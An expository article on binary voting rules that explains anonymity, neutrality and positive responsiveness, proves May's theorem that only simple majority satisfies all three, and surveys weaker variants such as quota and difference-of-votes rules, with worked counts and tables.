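# Anonymity, neutrality and the characterisation of voting rules for two alternatives

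## What do anonymity and neutrality require of a vote between two alternatives?

Anonymity and neutrality are two symmetry conditions on voting rules. A rule is anonymous if the result does not depend on who cast which vote, and neutral if it gives neither alternative an advantage. Both conditions belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' votes or preferences into decisions. The subject goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. It took its modern form around 1950, when the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down properties that a voting method might have and asked which methods have them, instead of examining methods one at a time. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, the mathematician May (1952) showed that majority rule is the only rule for two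 alternatives that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and a condition on how the result responds to changed votes.

A referendum, a motion before a committee and a jury's verdict all offer two alternatives. Restricting the analysis to two keeps the mathematics manageable because majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Condorcet discovered that with three or more alternatives, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

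### Votes, ballots and rules

Each voter i, numbered from 1 to n, has a vote xᵢ, which is 1 for the first alternative, −1 for the second, and 0 if the voter abstains or is indifferent. The list of votes x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is a profile. A binary voting rule is a function f that gives every possible profile exactly one result, where f(x) = 1 if the first alternative wins, −1 if the second wins, and 0 for a tie.

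Under this definition, a rule is the complete table of profiles and results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that such a table is not a set of instructions, so two procedures that always give the same result count as one rule. Majority rule among two people and majority rule among three are, strictly speaking, different functions, because their tables have different sizes. The table must also give a result for every profile. Some authors list this requirement as a separate condition, universal domain, but here it is part of what "function" means.

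Under strict ballots every voter must choose a side, so no vote has the value 0. *A tour of social choice theory* (Manning, 2025) uses strict ballots but allows the result to be a tie, while *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2020) also allows abstention, as May did. With three voters and three possible results, strict ballots give 2³ = 8 profiles and 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. If voters may abstain, there are 27 profiles and about 7.6 trillion rules. Allowing abstention also changes which rules satisfy which conditions, as the case of dictatorship will show.

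### The two symmetries

The textbook chapter *What's So Good About Majority Rule?* contains a deliberately bad rule that is useful for seeing how the conditions work. Three children, Zoey, Asher and Caden, vote on whether Juan or Melisa, their parents, should plan the next family holiday, and a friend supplies the rule. With 1 for Juan and −1 for Melisa, and the votes in the order of the children's names, three rows of its table are:

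- f(1, −1, −1) = 1
- f(1, 1, −1) = −1
- f(−1, −1, 1) = −1

A voting rule is anonymous if permuting the votes among the voters never changes the result: f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) for every profile and every permutation π of the voters. The holiday rule violates anonymity because Juan has one supporter in each of the first and third rows, but he wins when that supporter is Zoey and loses when it is Caden.

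Equivalently, a rule is anonymous if its result depends only on how many votes there are of each kind. Rearranging a profile doesn't change the counts, so any rule that uses only the counts is anonymous. Conversely, two profiles with the same counts are rearrangements of each other, so an anonymous rule must give them the same result. Let p be the number of votes for the first alternative and q the number for the second, so that n − p − q voters abstain. An anonymous rule is then a function g(p, q). With strict ballots, q = n − p, so the result depends only on p. Abstentions can still affect the result under an anonymous rule, as when a committee declares a tie unless at least half of its members vote.

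The textbook chapter defines anonymity using swaps between two voters instead of arbitrary permutations. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, point out that the two definitions are satisfied by exactly the same rules, because a series of pairwise swaps can produce any permutation. A secret ballot makes anonymity unavoidable, since whoever counts the papers cannot tell the voters apart. A parliament that records every name in a roll call can also use an anonymous rule, but a committee whose chair decides tied votes is not using one.

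Neutrality requires a voting rule to treat the two alternatives alike. If every voter switches sides, the result must switch too, and a tie must stay a tie. Switching sides changes the sign of every vote and leaves abstentions at 0, so neutrality means that f(−x) = −f(x) for every profile x. Mathematicians call a function with this property odd, and *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) uses that word for voting rules. The holiday rule also fails neutrality, because its second and third rows are reversals of each other and Melisa wins both.

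An anonymous and neutral rule is a function g of the two vote counts that satisfies g(q, p) = −g(p, q). Setting p = q gives g(p, p) = −g(p, p), so g(p, p) = 0, and the rule must return a tie whenever the two sides are equal in number. Anonymity and neutrality impose few other restrictions. With three voters and strict ballots, a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote can each result in a win for either alternative or a tie, and the results of 0–3 and 1–2 follow by reversal. This allows nine rules, including minority rule, under which the alternative with fewer votes wins.

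For three or more alternatives, some of the literature uses "neutrality" to mean a stronger condition. Endriss and Schmidtlein use the direct extension, in which permuting the names of the alternatives on every ballot permutes them in the outcome in the same way. Mihara (1997), in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, uses a stronger definition. If every voter ranks x against y in one profile just as that voter ranks x′ against y′ in another, then the group's ranking of x against y in the first profile must match its ranking of x′ against y′ in the second. Setting x′ = x and y′ = y gives Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes independence as the condition that individual preferences "among just this pair" determine the social comparison of any two alternatives.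 *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* also treats independence as a consequence of neutrality.

The two definitions differ when there are three or more alternatives. The Borda count, which awards points by position in each voter's ranking, passes the renaming test but violates independence. With only two alternatives, there is no third alternative that could be irrelevant, so both definitions reduce to f(−x) = −f(x).

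### Responsiveness and ties

Minority rule is anonymous and neutral but absurd, so a further condition must connect the result to the direction in which people vote. The weaker such condition is monotonicity, which requires that added support for an alternative never make its result worse. In symbols, if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every voter i, then f(x) ≥ f(y). The holiday rule also fails this condition, because Juan wins with Zoey's vote alone and loses once Asher joins her.

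Positive responsiveness is stronger. If an alternative wins or ties and one voter moves towards it, it must then win outright. In symbols, if f(x) is 0 or 1, and y is the same profile with one vote raised, then f(y) = 1. This condition is written for the first alternative, but it also covers the second. Suppose the second alternative wins or ties and one vote falls. If the second did not then win outright, the first would win or tie, and raising the vote back would make the first win. But the first did not win in the original profile, so the second must win after the vote falls.

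A rule can be monotone without being positively responsive. Under the unanimity rule with three voters, an alternative wins only if all three support it, and the result is otherwise a tie. This rule is monotone because extra support never hurts an alternative. It is not positively responsive because the result remains a tie when a voter switches to the first alternative, changing the votes from (1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, −1).

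A rule is resolute if it never returns a tie, so f(x) ≠ 0 for every x. Simple majority among three voters is resolute with strict ballots but not when voters may abstain, since (1, −1, 0) produces a tie. No neutral rule is resolute once abstention is possible, because swapping the alternatives leaves the profile in which everybody abstains unchanged, and the rule must then return a tie. For a resolute rule, monotonicity and positive responsiveness are equivalent, because there are no ties to break.

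These names refer to different conditions in different works. Manning uses "positive responsiveness" for plain monotonicity, while *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022) uses "monotone" for positive responsiveness. According to Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, May's own terms include "egalitarian" for anonymous and "decisive" for a rule that gives every profile exactly one result, where a tie counts as a result. Other works, including *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), allow only 1 and −1 as results of an ordinary voting rule and so make resoluteness part of the definition.

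### Five rules against the conditions

The table below assumes strict ballots and at least three voters. Under the two-thirds rule, the first alternative is a proposed change and the second is the status quo. The change wins if it gets more than two thirds of the votes; otherwise the status quo wins. Under the odd-or-even rule, the first alternative wins if it has an odd number of supporters; otherwise the second wins.

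| Rule | Anonymous | Neutral | Monotone | Positively responsive | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | only if n is odd |
| Two thirds, else status quo | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dictatorship | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Always a tie | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Odd or even | yes | only if n is odd | no | no | yes |

With three voters, the two-thirds rule keeps the status quo at (1, 1, −1), because two votes are not more than two thirds of three. It also keeps the status quo at the reversed profile (−1, −1, 1), so it violates neutrality. If "at least two thirds" were enough, two votes out of three would carry the change and the rule would be the same as simple majority for three voters, but with four voters the bias towards the status quo would return. Requiring more than two thirds for either alternative, and declaring a tie otherwise,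 restores neutrality. However, this rule violates positive responsiveness, since one extra vote in the middle range leaves the result a tie.

Dictatorship, the rule f(x) = xⱼ for some fixed voter j, has so many entries of "yes" because it passes every test that does not compare voters. But its positive responsiveness depends on strict ballots. If the dictator may abstain, an abstention by the dictator produces a tie that no other voter can break, so the rule loses both positive responsiveness and resoluteness.

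The odd-or-even rule is neutral for odd n because reversing every vote turns p supporters into n − p, and one of those numbers is odd and the other even. For three voters, the rule is the product x₁x₂x₃. Changing any one vote flips the result, and in half of these cases the alternative that gains the vote goes from winning to losing.

A winning coalition is a set of voters who decide the result whenever they all vote the same way, however the others vote. With three voters and strict ballots, any two form a winning coalition under simple majority, while under a dictatorship the dictator forms one alone. The theory of simple games starts from lists of winning coalitions.

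### What a characterisation theorem is

A characterisation theorem gives a list of conditions and proves that one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies them all and that no other rule does. The first half usually only requires checking each condition, and Hansen's slides describe it as "Quite trivial" for majority rule. The second half is harder because it has to exclude every other rule, which for three voters who may abstain means trillions of tables.

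Endriss and Schmidtlein describe the logic in terms of sets. Each condition corresponds to the set of rules that satisfy it, and imposing several conditions means taking the overlap of their sets. If the overlap contains a single rule, the conditions characterise that rule. If it is empty, the result is an impossibility theorem, such as Arrow's famous theorem.

With three voters and strict ballots, there are 6,561 possible rules. Of these, 81 are anonymous, because an anonymous rule assigns one result to each of the four possible numbers of supporters. There are also 81 neutral rules, because the eight profiles form four pairs of opposites and the result for one profile in a pair fixes the result for the other. Nine rules are both anonymous and neutral. Of these nine, only simple majority is positively responsive, and May's theorem extends this result to any number of voters.

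The two counts of 81 happen to be equal with three voters. With ten voters there are 3¹¹ = 177,147 anonymous rules and 3⁵¹² neutral ones, so anonymity excludes far more. Endriss and Schmidtlein propose to measure the strength of a condition as the share of all rules that it excludes. For neutrality with three voters and two alternatives, their formula gives 80/81, or about 0.988. They print 0.9375 for this case, but that is the value for resolute rules, of which 16 out of 256 are neutral.

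Social choice theorists call such conditions axioms, which can mislead. Endriss and Schmidtlein describe a logician's axiom as "obviously true" and a social choice theorist's as "obviously desirable", which leaves more room for dispute. A characterisation therefore supports a rule only as far as its conditions deserve support. But it lets people dispute the conditions one at a time, and the table shows some of what each condition rules out for strict ballots. Someone who accepts neutrality and positive responsiveness but drops anonymity needs another reason to reject dictatorship. Dropping neutrality admits the two-thirds rule, which many constitutions use on purpose, and dropping positive responsiveness admits the rule that always returns a tie.

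## Why do the two symmetries and responsiveness leave only majority rule?

According to May's theorem, simple majority rule is the only binary voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Under this rule, the alternative with more votes wins, and equal numbers of votes give a tie. In symbols, f(x) = sgn(x₁ + … + xₙ), where sgn is 1 for a positive sum, −1 for a negative sum and 0 for a sum of zero.

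May published the theorem in 1952, a year after Arrow's book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Arrow had proved that with three or more alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets three conditions at once: the group must prefer a to b if everyone does, its ranking must satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, and no voter may be a dictator. With two alternatives, many rules meet all three conditions, including simple majority and the rule that requires two thirds of the votes for either alternative and otherwise declares a tie.

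May wanted "to throw light on Arrow's interesting results" (quoted in Moss and Pedersen 2026, *The Measurable Majority*). His theorem shows what singles out majority rule when there are two alternatives, which Arrow's conditions leave open. It therefore also shows what a group gives up by using another rule. In May's summary, any other rule will sometimes "fail to give a definite result", favour one individual, favour one alternative, or fail to respond positively to individual preferences. The first of these failures violates decisiveness, the fourth condition on his list, which every binary voting rule meets by definition.

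### The proof

Majority rule meets the conditions because rearranging the votes leaves their sum unchanged, reversing them all changes the sign of the sum, and raising one vote increases the sum. For the converse, let f be any anonymous, neutral and positively responsive rule.

1. By anonymity, f is a function g(p, q) of the numbers of votes for the first and second alternatives.
2. By neutrality, g(p, p) = 0, so equal counts give a tie.
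3. Take a profile with q votes on each side and at least one abstainer. If one abstainer now votes for the first alternative, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win, so g(q + 1, q) = 1.
4. Each further abstainer who joins the first alternative leaves it winning, so g(p, q) = 1 whenever p > q. Neutrality then gives g(q, p) = −1.

These steps reach every profile in which the first alternative leads. If p − q of its supporters abstain, the counts are equal, and those supporters can then return one at a time. May's proof is by induction on the margin p − q, with a one-vote lead as the base case.

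Five voters who may abstain have 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles, and the number of possible rules, 3²⁴³, has 116 digits. Anonymity reduces the 243 profiles to 21 pairs of counts, from 0–0 to 5–0 and 0–5, which leaves about 10.5 billion rules. Neutrality then forces ties at 0–0, 1–1 and 2–2, because reversing every vote leaves those counts unchanged. The other 18 pairs of counts form nine pairs of opposites, such as 3–1 and 1–3, and the result at one determines the result at its opposite, so 3⁹ = 19,683 rules remain.

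Positive responsiveness settles all nine. If the abstainer at 2–2 votes for the first alternative, that alternative wins 3–2. Adding votes for it from 1–1 makes it win at 2–1, 3–1 and 4–1, and adding them from 0–0 makes it win at every count from 1–0 to 5–0. Neutrality means the second alternative wins when these counts are reversed, so simple majority is the only rule left.

### When nobody may abstain

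The proof above uses abstainers to break ties. With strict ballots and an even number of voters, nearly the same argument works. If six voters divide 3–3, the result must be a tie. If one voter then switches to the first alternative, the vote becomes 4–2 and the first alternative must win. But an odd number of voters cannot divide equally, so the induction has no tie to start from.

A proof by Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, also covers this case. Suppose that five voters divide 3–2 for the first alternative, but the second wins or ties. If one of the three majority voters switches sides, the vote becomes 2–3, and positive responsiveness makes the second alternative win outright. But 2–3 is the reverse of 3–2, so anonymity and neutrality require the first alternative to win or tie there. This contradiction means the first alternative must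 win at 3–2. The same argument works for a lead of k votes, with k voters switching one after another.

Holliday and Pacuit also show that the two symmetries and a weaker condition than May's leave only majority rule. May's condition applies even when a voter moves only halfway, from opposition to abstention or from abstention to support. Their condition, which they call weak positive responsiveness, applies only when a voter switches from one alternative to the other.

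Some teaching materials state narrower versions of the theorem. The slides *May's Theorem* assume an odd number of voters, but their proof, illustrated with seven voters, never uses that assumption. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives one version for an odd number of voters and resolute rules, where plain monotonicity is enough, and another that allows ties.

### When some profiles are excluded

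Positive responsiveness compares two profiles, so it applies only if a rule must give a result for both. This matters for theorems that cover only some profiles. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, study votes in which one alternative beats every other by a strict majority. With two alternatives, this excludes tied profiles.

With strict ballots and an odd number of voters, ties cannot occur, so excluding tied profiles removes nothing. If the number is even, the exclusion means that no single change of vote can turn an allowed profile where the first alternative leads into one where the second leads. For example, if six voters divide 4–2 and one member of the majority switches, the result is 3–3, which is excluded.

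Horan and colleagues' counterexample uses this gap. Their rule lets an alternative win if it leads by more than two votes and otherwise declares a tie. With six voters it gives these results:

| Vote | 6–0 | 5–1 | 4–2 | 3–3 | 2–4 | 1–5 | 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1 | 1 | 0 | excluded | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The rule is anonymous and neutral. It also passes every available test of single-voter responsiveness. If one voter switches to the leader at 4–2, the profile becomes 5–1 and the leader wins, while a switch the other way gives 3–3, which is outside the set. Yet the rule is not majority rule, under which the first alternative would win at 4–2.

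A stronger condition, full positive responsiveness, rules out such counterexamples because it applies to changes by several voters at once. If two voters switch to the first alternative together, 2–4 becomes 4–2. Since the first alternative tied at 2–4, it must win at 4–2, but it does not win under the counterexample rule.

In a working paper with the same title, Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2018) described the single-voter and many-voter conditions as equivalent because repeated single changes add up to a joint one. The conditions are equivalent if every profile along the way is allowed. After publication they corrected their statement of May's theorem, and the corrected version of June 2020 requires full positive responsiveness when the number of voters is even and the set of allowed profiles may omit tied ones.

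The corrected statement is still slightly too broad. Under it, single-voter responsiveness is enough for any set of profiles that contains all the strict-ballot profiles and stays the same when voters or alternatives are renamed. Suppose five voters may cast any strict ballots, and the only other allowed profiles have three votes for one alternative and two abstentions. Changing a single vote never turns one of these extra profiles into another allowed profile. A rule can therefore return a tie on all the extra profiles, follow the majority on the strict ones, and satisfy all three conditions.

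Full positive responsiveness excludes this rule too, and makes the theorem hold for every set of profiles that is unchanged by renaming. If the first alternative leads p–q and p − q of its supporters switch together, the vote becomes q–p, which is also in the set. Holliday and Pacuit's contradiction then follows without any profiles in between.

### Proofs checked by computer

In *May's Theorem*, Gammie (2008) proved the theorem in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and the rules of logic. He followed a generalisation by the economist Amartya Sen, in which voters rank any number of alternatives and the group compares them in pairs, with cycles allowed in the group's comparisons. This version uses a stronger neutrality condition that implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so each pair can be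 treated as a separate vote.

Gammie first shows that two profiles with the same counts for a pair must give the same result for that pair, by matching their voters one-to-one. It follows that two alternatives with equal support tie. When one alternative has more support, he makes its surplus supporters indifferent, which produces a tied profile. His version of positive responsiveness applies to several voters at once, so he can restore all their votes together and needs no induction on the margin.

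*Formalizing May's Theorem* presents a proof in another proof assistant, Coq, and describes it as the first mechanised proof as far as its author knows, although Gammie began his in October 2008. The Coq proof instead considers the six ways a rule can disagree with majority rule, two for each of the three possible majority results, and uses neutrality to reduce them to three. In each case it reverses every vote, switches as many votes as needed to restore the original counts, and then swaps votes between voters to recover the original profile. It follows Holliday and Pacuit's argument in the opposite direction and never uses an abstainer to break a tie.

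Formalising May's theorem makes its assumptions explicit, even though the theorem was hardly in doubt. The Coq proof needs an extra axiom that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.

### No condition is redundant

Gammie left the independence of the conditions to future work. A single rule that violates one condition and satisfies the others is enough to prove on paper that the condition is not redundant.

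Without anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness do not guarantee majority rule. Counting the first voter's vote twice and everyone else's once gives a rule that is neutral and, because every vote has positive weight, positively responsive. But with five voters, (1, 1, −1, −1, −1) gives a tie, while (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1) gives the second alternative a win, although both profiles have two votes for the first alternative and three for the second. Unequal weights do not always violate anonymity. With strict ballots, three voters with weights 3, 2 and 2 have simple majority rule, because any two of them outweigh the third.

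Neutrality is needed to rule out simple majority with every tie given to the first alternative. This rule is positively responsive, because the first alternative keeps its win when it gains support and the second wins only when it is strictly ahead. It violates neutrality when the counts are equal. With strict ballots and an odd number of voters, the counts cannot be equal, so the rule is the same as simple majority. Hansen's slides on May's paper cover this case with a rule under which the first alternative wins if it has more than twice as many votes as the second, ties if it has exactly twice as many, and otherwise loses.

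For positive responsiveness, the rule that always returns a tie is enough.

In a short follow-up paper in 1953, May proved that the conditions are completely independent, meaning that every combination of satisfied and violated conditions occurs in some rule. The table shows all eight combinations of the three conditions for five voters who may abstain.

| Anonymous | Neutral | Positively responsive | Rule |
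|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Simple majority |
| no | yes | yes | Majority, with voter 1 counted twice |
| yes | no | yes | Majority, with ties going to the first alternative |
| yes | yes | no | Always a tie |
| no | no | yes | Voter 1 counted twice, with ties going to the first alternative |
| no | yes | no | The opposite of voter 1's vote |
| yes | no | no | The first alternative wins if all five support it; otherwise a tie |
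| no | no | no | The first alternative wins if voter 1 opposes it; otherwise a tie |

Complete independence is stronger than non-redundancy because it also rules out connections between violations, such as a theorem that any rule failing both anonymity and neutrality must also fail positive responsiveness.

### Is positive responsiveness too demanding?

The theorem has a short proof, but it has influenced political theory. Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006), note that social choice theorists regard it as a minor classic, while theorists of democracy treat it as a major result. Robert Dahl used it as one of his four justifications for majority rule. How well it justifies majority rule depends on its conditions, and positive responsiveness is the one that Duggan (2017), in *May's theorem in one dimension*, calls "restrictive".

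Goodin and List's wording shows that responsiveness requires monotonicity and also that a change of votes break any tie. The second requirement is very demanding, because a single changed vote must be enough to break the tie, however large the electorate.

Responsiveness excludes even some monotone rules, such as the two-thirds rule with ties, one of the examples in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*. With 1,000 voters and strict ballots, an alternative needs 667 votes to win under this rule, so 501–499 is a tie just as 500–500 is. A committee that declares a tie whenever too few members vote violates responsiveness in the same way.

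The proof sharpens the objection. Anonymity and neutrality already require a tie when the counts are equal, so adding positive responsiveness amounts to requiring that a one-vote lead be enough to win, which is very close to the definition of simple majority. Someone who doubts that a one-vote lead should settle a question has no reason to accept positive responsiveness, so the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

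Part of the reply is that some such condition is needed to exclude the rule that always returns a tie. Holliday and Pacuit make the same point about their theorem for three alternatives, where weak positive responsiveness gives the other conditions their "bite". Their version is less demanding, since a tie need not break when a voter moves only to or from abstention. But it must still break when one voter changes sides, so the two-thirds rule remains excluded.

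Duggan drops positive responsiveness altogether but needs additional assumptions. In his simplest result, the alternatives lie on a line, each voter has a favourite and, on either side of it, prefers alternatives closer to it, and the group's preferences must be transitive. This argument does not work when there are only two alternatives, because transitivity then excludes nothing.

Horan and colleagues offer a reply that does apply to two alternatives. They replace positive responsiveness with monotonicity and then look for the rule that returns the fewest ties. Simple majority is the most selective of the anonymous, neutral and monotone rules: it returns a tie only where all the others do, and wherever another rule returns a winner, it returns the same one. They call this an "appealing alternative to May's theorem" and were surprised to find no earlier reference to it.

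An anonymous, neutral and monotone rule can never choose the alternative with fewer votes, so it can differ from majority rule only by declaring a tie when one side is ahead. The proof is a variation on the earlier one. Suppose that such a rule lets the second alternative win although the first leads p–q. If p − q supporters of the first alternative switch to the second, the vote becomes q–p, and by monotonicity the second alternative still wins. But this is the reverse of the original vote, so neutrality requires the first alternative to win, which is a contradiction.

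This reply answers the objection that May's theorem depends on an extreme assumption about single votes, but it assumes that fewer ties are better. That assumption is reasonable for a group that has to choose one of the two alternatives and would otherwise toss a coin. It is less convincing for a committee that treats a tie as a decision to wait until more members agree.

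## Which rules remain if one vote need not break a tie?

If monotonicity replaces positive responsiveness in May's theorem, simple majority is no longer the only rule that meets the conditions. With strict ballots, the others are those with a higher quota and the one that always returns a tie. If voters may abstain, far more rules qualify, because the number of votes needed to win can depend on how many people vote.

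### Five voters who must choose a side

With five voters and strict ballots, an anonymous rule assigns one of three results to each possible number of supporters of the first alternative, from 0 to 5, so there are 3⁶ = 729 anonymous rules. Under a neutral rule, the result for 5 supporters determines the result for 0, the result for 4 determines the result for 1, and the result for 3 determines the result for 2. That leaves three free choices, so 3³ = 27 of the 729 rules are neutral.

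Each of the 27 rules lets the larger side win, lose or tie at 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. A monotone rule never lets the larger side lose, and an alternative that wins with three votes must also win with four or five. So a monotone rule depends only on the smallest number of votes that wins, and there are four possibilities:

| Rule | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 3 (simple majority) | win | win | win |
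| Quota of 4 | win | win | tie |
| Quota of 5 (unanimity) | win | tie | tie |
| Always a tie | tie | tie | tie |

Only the first rule satisfies positive responsiveness. The other three give a tie at both 2–3 and 3–2, even though one voter has changed sides.

For n voters there are 3ⁿ⁺¹ anonymous rules. If n is odd, neutrality leaves (n + 1)/2 free choices. If n is even, an equal division must be a tie, which leaves n/2 free choices. In both cases, there are 3^⌈n/2⌉ anonymous and neutral rules, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Of these, ⌈n/2⌉ + 1 are monotone, one for each quota above half plus the rule that always ties, so a committee of 100 has 51 monotone rules.

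Dropping neutrality but keeping positive responsiveness gives a different family of rules, with 13 members for five voters. The family is this small because positive responsiveness allows a tie for at most one number of supporters. Hoots and Powers (2015), in *Anonymous and positively responsive aggregation rules*, characterise it by pairs of quotas.

### Quotas that depend on turnout

Now suppose voters may abstain, and m of the n voters take part. For a fixed m, this is a vote with strict ballots, so an anonymous, neutral and monotone rule must again use a quota q(m) greater than m/2. If the quota is m + 1, neither alternative can win at that turnout.

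Monotonicity also restricts how the quota changes with turnout. If an alternative wins with exactly q(m) votes and an abstainer joins its supporters, it must still win, so q(m + 1) is at most q(m) + 1. If an alternative wins with exactly q(m + 1) votes at turnout m + 1 and one of its opponents abstains instead, it must still win, so q(m) is at most q(m + 1). Each additional voter therefore either leaves the quota unchanged or raises it by one. Weisstein's *Quota System* gives the same conditions in terms of the number of abstainers.

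These steps are enough to count the rules. When nobody votes, the result must be a tie, so q(0) = 1. Each row below shows the number of ways to reach each quota at that turnout. Each entry is the sum of the entry directly above it and the entry above and to the left. A dash marks a quota that is too low or cannot be reached.

| People voting | Quota 1 | Quota 2 | Quota 3 | Quota 4 | Quota 5 | Quota 6 | Total |
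|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | – | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | – | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | – | 6 |
| 4 | – | – | 5 | 4 | 1 | – | 10 |
| 5 | – | – | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

With five voters, four rules remain if ballots are strict and 20 remain if voters may abstain. When all five vote, an alternative needs three votes to win under five of the 20 rules, four votes under nine, and all five votes under another five. The remaining rule always ties.

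The totals are the middle numbers in the rows of Pascal's triangle. For n voters, the total is C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Young, Taylor and Zwicker found this formula in 1995. Llamazares, in *An Application of Binomial Coefficients to Social Choice Theory*, derives it differently, by letting the number of votes needed depend on the number of opponents instead of on turnout. He also gives formulas for weaker sets of conditions, including the count of anonymous and neutral rules from Perry and Powers's *Aggregation rules that satisfy anonymity and neutrality* (2008).

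| Conditions | Strict ballots | Five voters | Abstention allowed | Five voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 3^(n+1) | 729 | 3^((n+1)(n+2)/2) | 10,460,353,203 |
| Anonymous, neutral | 3^⌈n/2⌉ | 27 | 3^⌊(n+1)²/4⌋ | 19,683 |
| Anonymous, neutral, monotone | ⌈n/2⌉ + 1 | 4 | C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) | 20 |
| Anonymous, neutral, positively responsive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For 100 members, abstention raises the number of anonymous, neutral and monotone rules from 51 to about 2 × 10²⁹.

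With three voters, only six rules remain, which Llamazares lists. Four are simple majority, unanimity, the rule that always ties, and absolute majority, which here requires two votes whether or not the third person takes part. The fifth, Pareto majority, lets an alternative win with one vote if nobody opposes it. The sixth requires two votes and no opponents.

A common kind of quorum, a minimum turnout, is not in the family. Suppose a committee of 100 declares a tie unless at least 50 members vote, and otherwise follows the majority. Then 49–0 is a tie, but if a 50th member votes for the second alternative, the first wins 49–1. A vote against the first alternative has made it win, which violates monotonicity. Requiring a minimum number of supporters instead of a minimum turnout avoids this problem.

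### One vote under several majorities

Most of the rules in this enormous family have no practical use. Llamazares, in *On the structure of voting systems between two alternatives*, points out that the familiar ones have a simple form, in which an alternative wins if

votes for > a × (votes against) + b.

The number b is the support that an alternative must exceed if nobody opposes it, and a is the further support it needs for each opposing vote. Both alternatives face the same requirement, and if neither meets it, the result is a tie. As far as he knows, no other form of rule is used in practice.

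- Simple majority has a = 1 and b = 0.
- Absolute majority requires more than half of all members, so a = 0 and b = n/2. A qualified majority of members replaces the half with a larger share.
- A qualified majority of votes cast requires more than a share s of the votes, not counting abstentions. This is the same as having more than s/(1 − s) times as many votes as the other side, so for two thirds a = 2 and b = 0.
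- A difference-of-votes rule requires a lead of more than k votes, so a = 1 and b = k.

Suppose that 40 of 100 members vote for the first alternative, 30 vote against it and 30 abstain. The table shows how many votes the first alternative needs against 30 opponents, the result, and the results of two other votes.

| Rule | Votes needed against 30 | 40–30 | 51–49 | 20–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 | win | win | win |
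| Absolute majority | 51 | tie | win | tie |
| More than two thirds of members | 67 | tie | tie | tie |
| More than 55% of votes cast | 37 | win | tie | win |
| More than two thirds of votes cast | 61 | tie | tie | win |
| Lead of more than 5 | 36 | win | tie | win |
| Lead of more than 10 | 41 | tie | tie | win |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the rules treat abstentions. Under absolute majority, abstaining hinders the first alternative as much as voting against it. A qualified majority of votes cast ignores abstentions, so the first alternative wins with 2–0 just as it does with 100–0. A difference-of-votes rule also compares only the votes cast, but it requires the same lead at any turnout. A lead of more than 10 is therefore impossible if ten members vote. If all 100 vote, it is easier to reach than two thirds, since 60–40 meets the first requirement but not the second.

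Semi-strict majorities are compromises between simple and absolute majority. They count each abstention as a fraction δ of a vote cast and require more than half of the resulting total. In the 40–30 vote, the total is 70 + 30δ, so the first alternative needs more than 35 + 15δ votes. Its 40 votes are enough only if δ is below one third.

Llamazares (2005), in *The forgotten decision rules*, argues for difference-of-votes rules by pointing to the faults of other rules. With 101 members, simple majority lets an alternative win 1–0 while 100 members abstain. Absolute majority prevents this, but under it an alternative wins at 51–50 and not at 50–0, which he calls paradoxical. Under either rule, one member can reverse a 51–50 result by changing sides. If a rule instead requires a lead of more than 25, a win needs at least 26 votes, and no group of fewer than 26 members can reverse it. But when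 everybody votes, this rule is much stricter than absolute majority, since 63–38 is a tie.

### Which conditions single out the difference-of-votes rules?

Peter Fishburn and Donald Saari mentioned these rules in earlier works but did not analyse them. García-Lapresta and Llamazares gave the first characterisations in *Majority decisions based on difference of votes* (2001), using averages of graded preferences. In the simplest version, each supporter counts as 1, each abstainer as ½ and each opponent as 0. The first alternative leads by more than k votes exactly when the average exceeds ½ + k/(2n). With 40 votes for the first alternative, 30 against and 30 abstentions, the average is 0.55. The first alternative therefore wins if k = 9, where the threshold is 0.545, and ties if k = 10, where the threshold is 0.55.

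Llamazares later gave characterisations in terms of votes alone. His main new condition, cancellation, requires the result to stay the same if one supporter and one opponent both abstain instead. He proves that, for three or more voters, a rule is a difference-of-votes rule for some k from 0 to n − 1 if and only if it is anonymous, neutral, monotone, cancellative and weakly Pareto. Weak Pareto requires an alternative to win if everybody votes for it.

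The proof first uses cancellation to reduce any vote to one in which at most one side has support. For example, 40–30 becomes 10–0. By anonymity, only the number of unopposed votes then matters. Zero votes give a tie by neutrality, and n unopposed votes give a win by weak Pareto. By monotonicity, ties change to wins at a single point in between, and k is the largest number of unopposed votes that still gives a tie.

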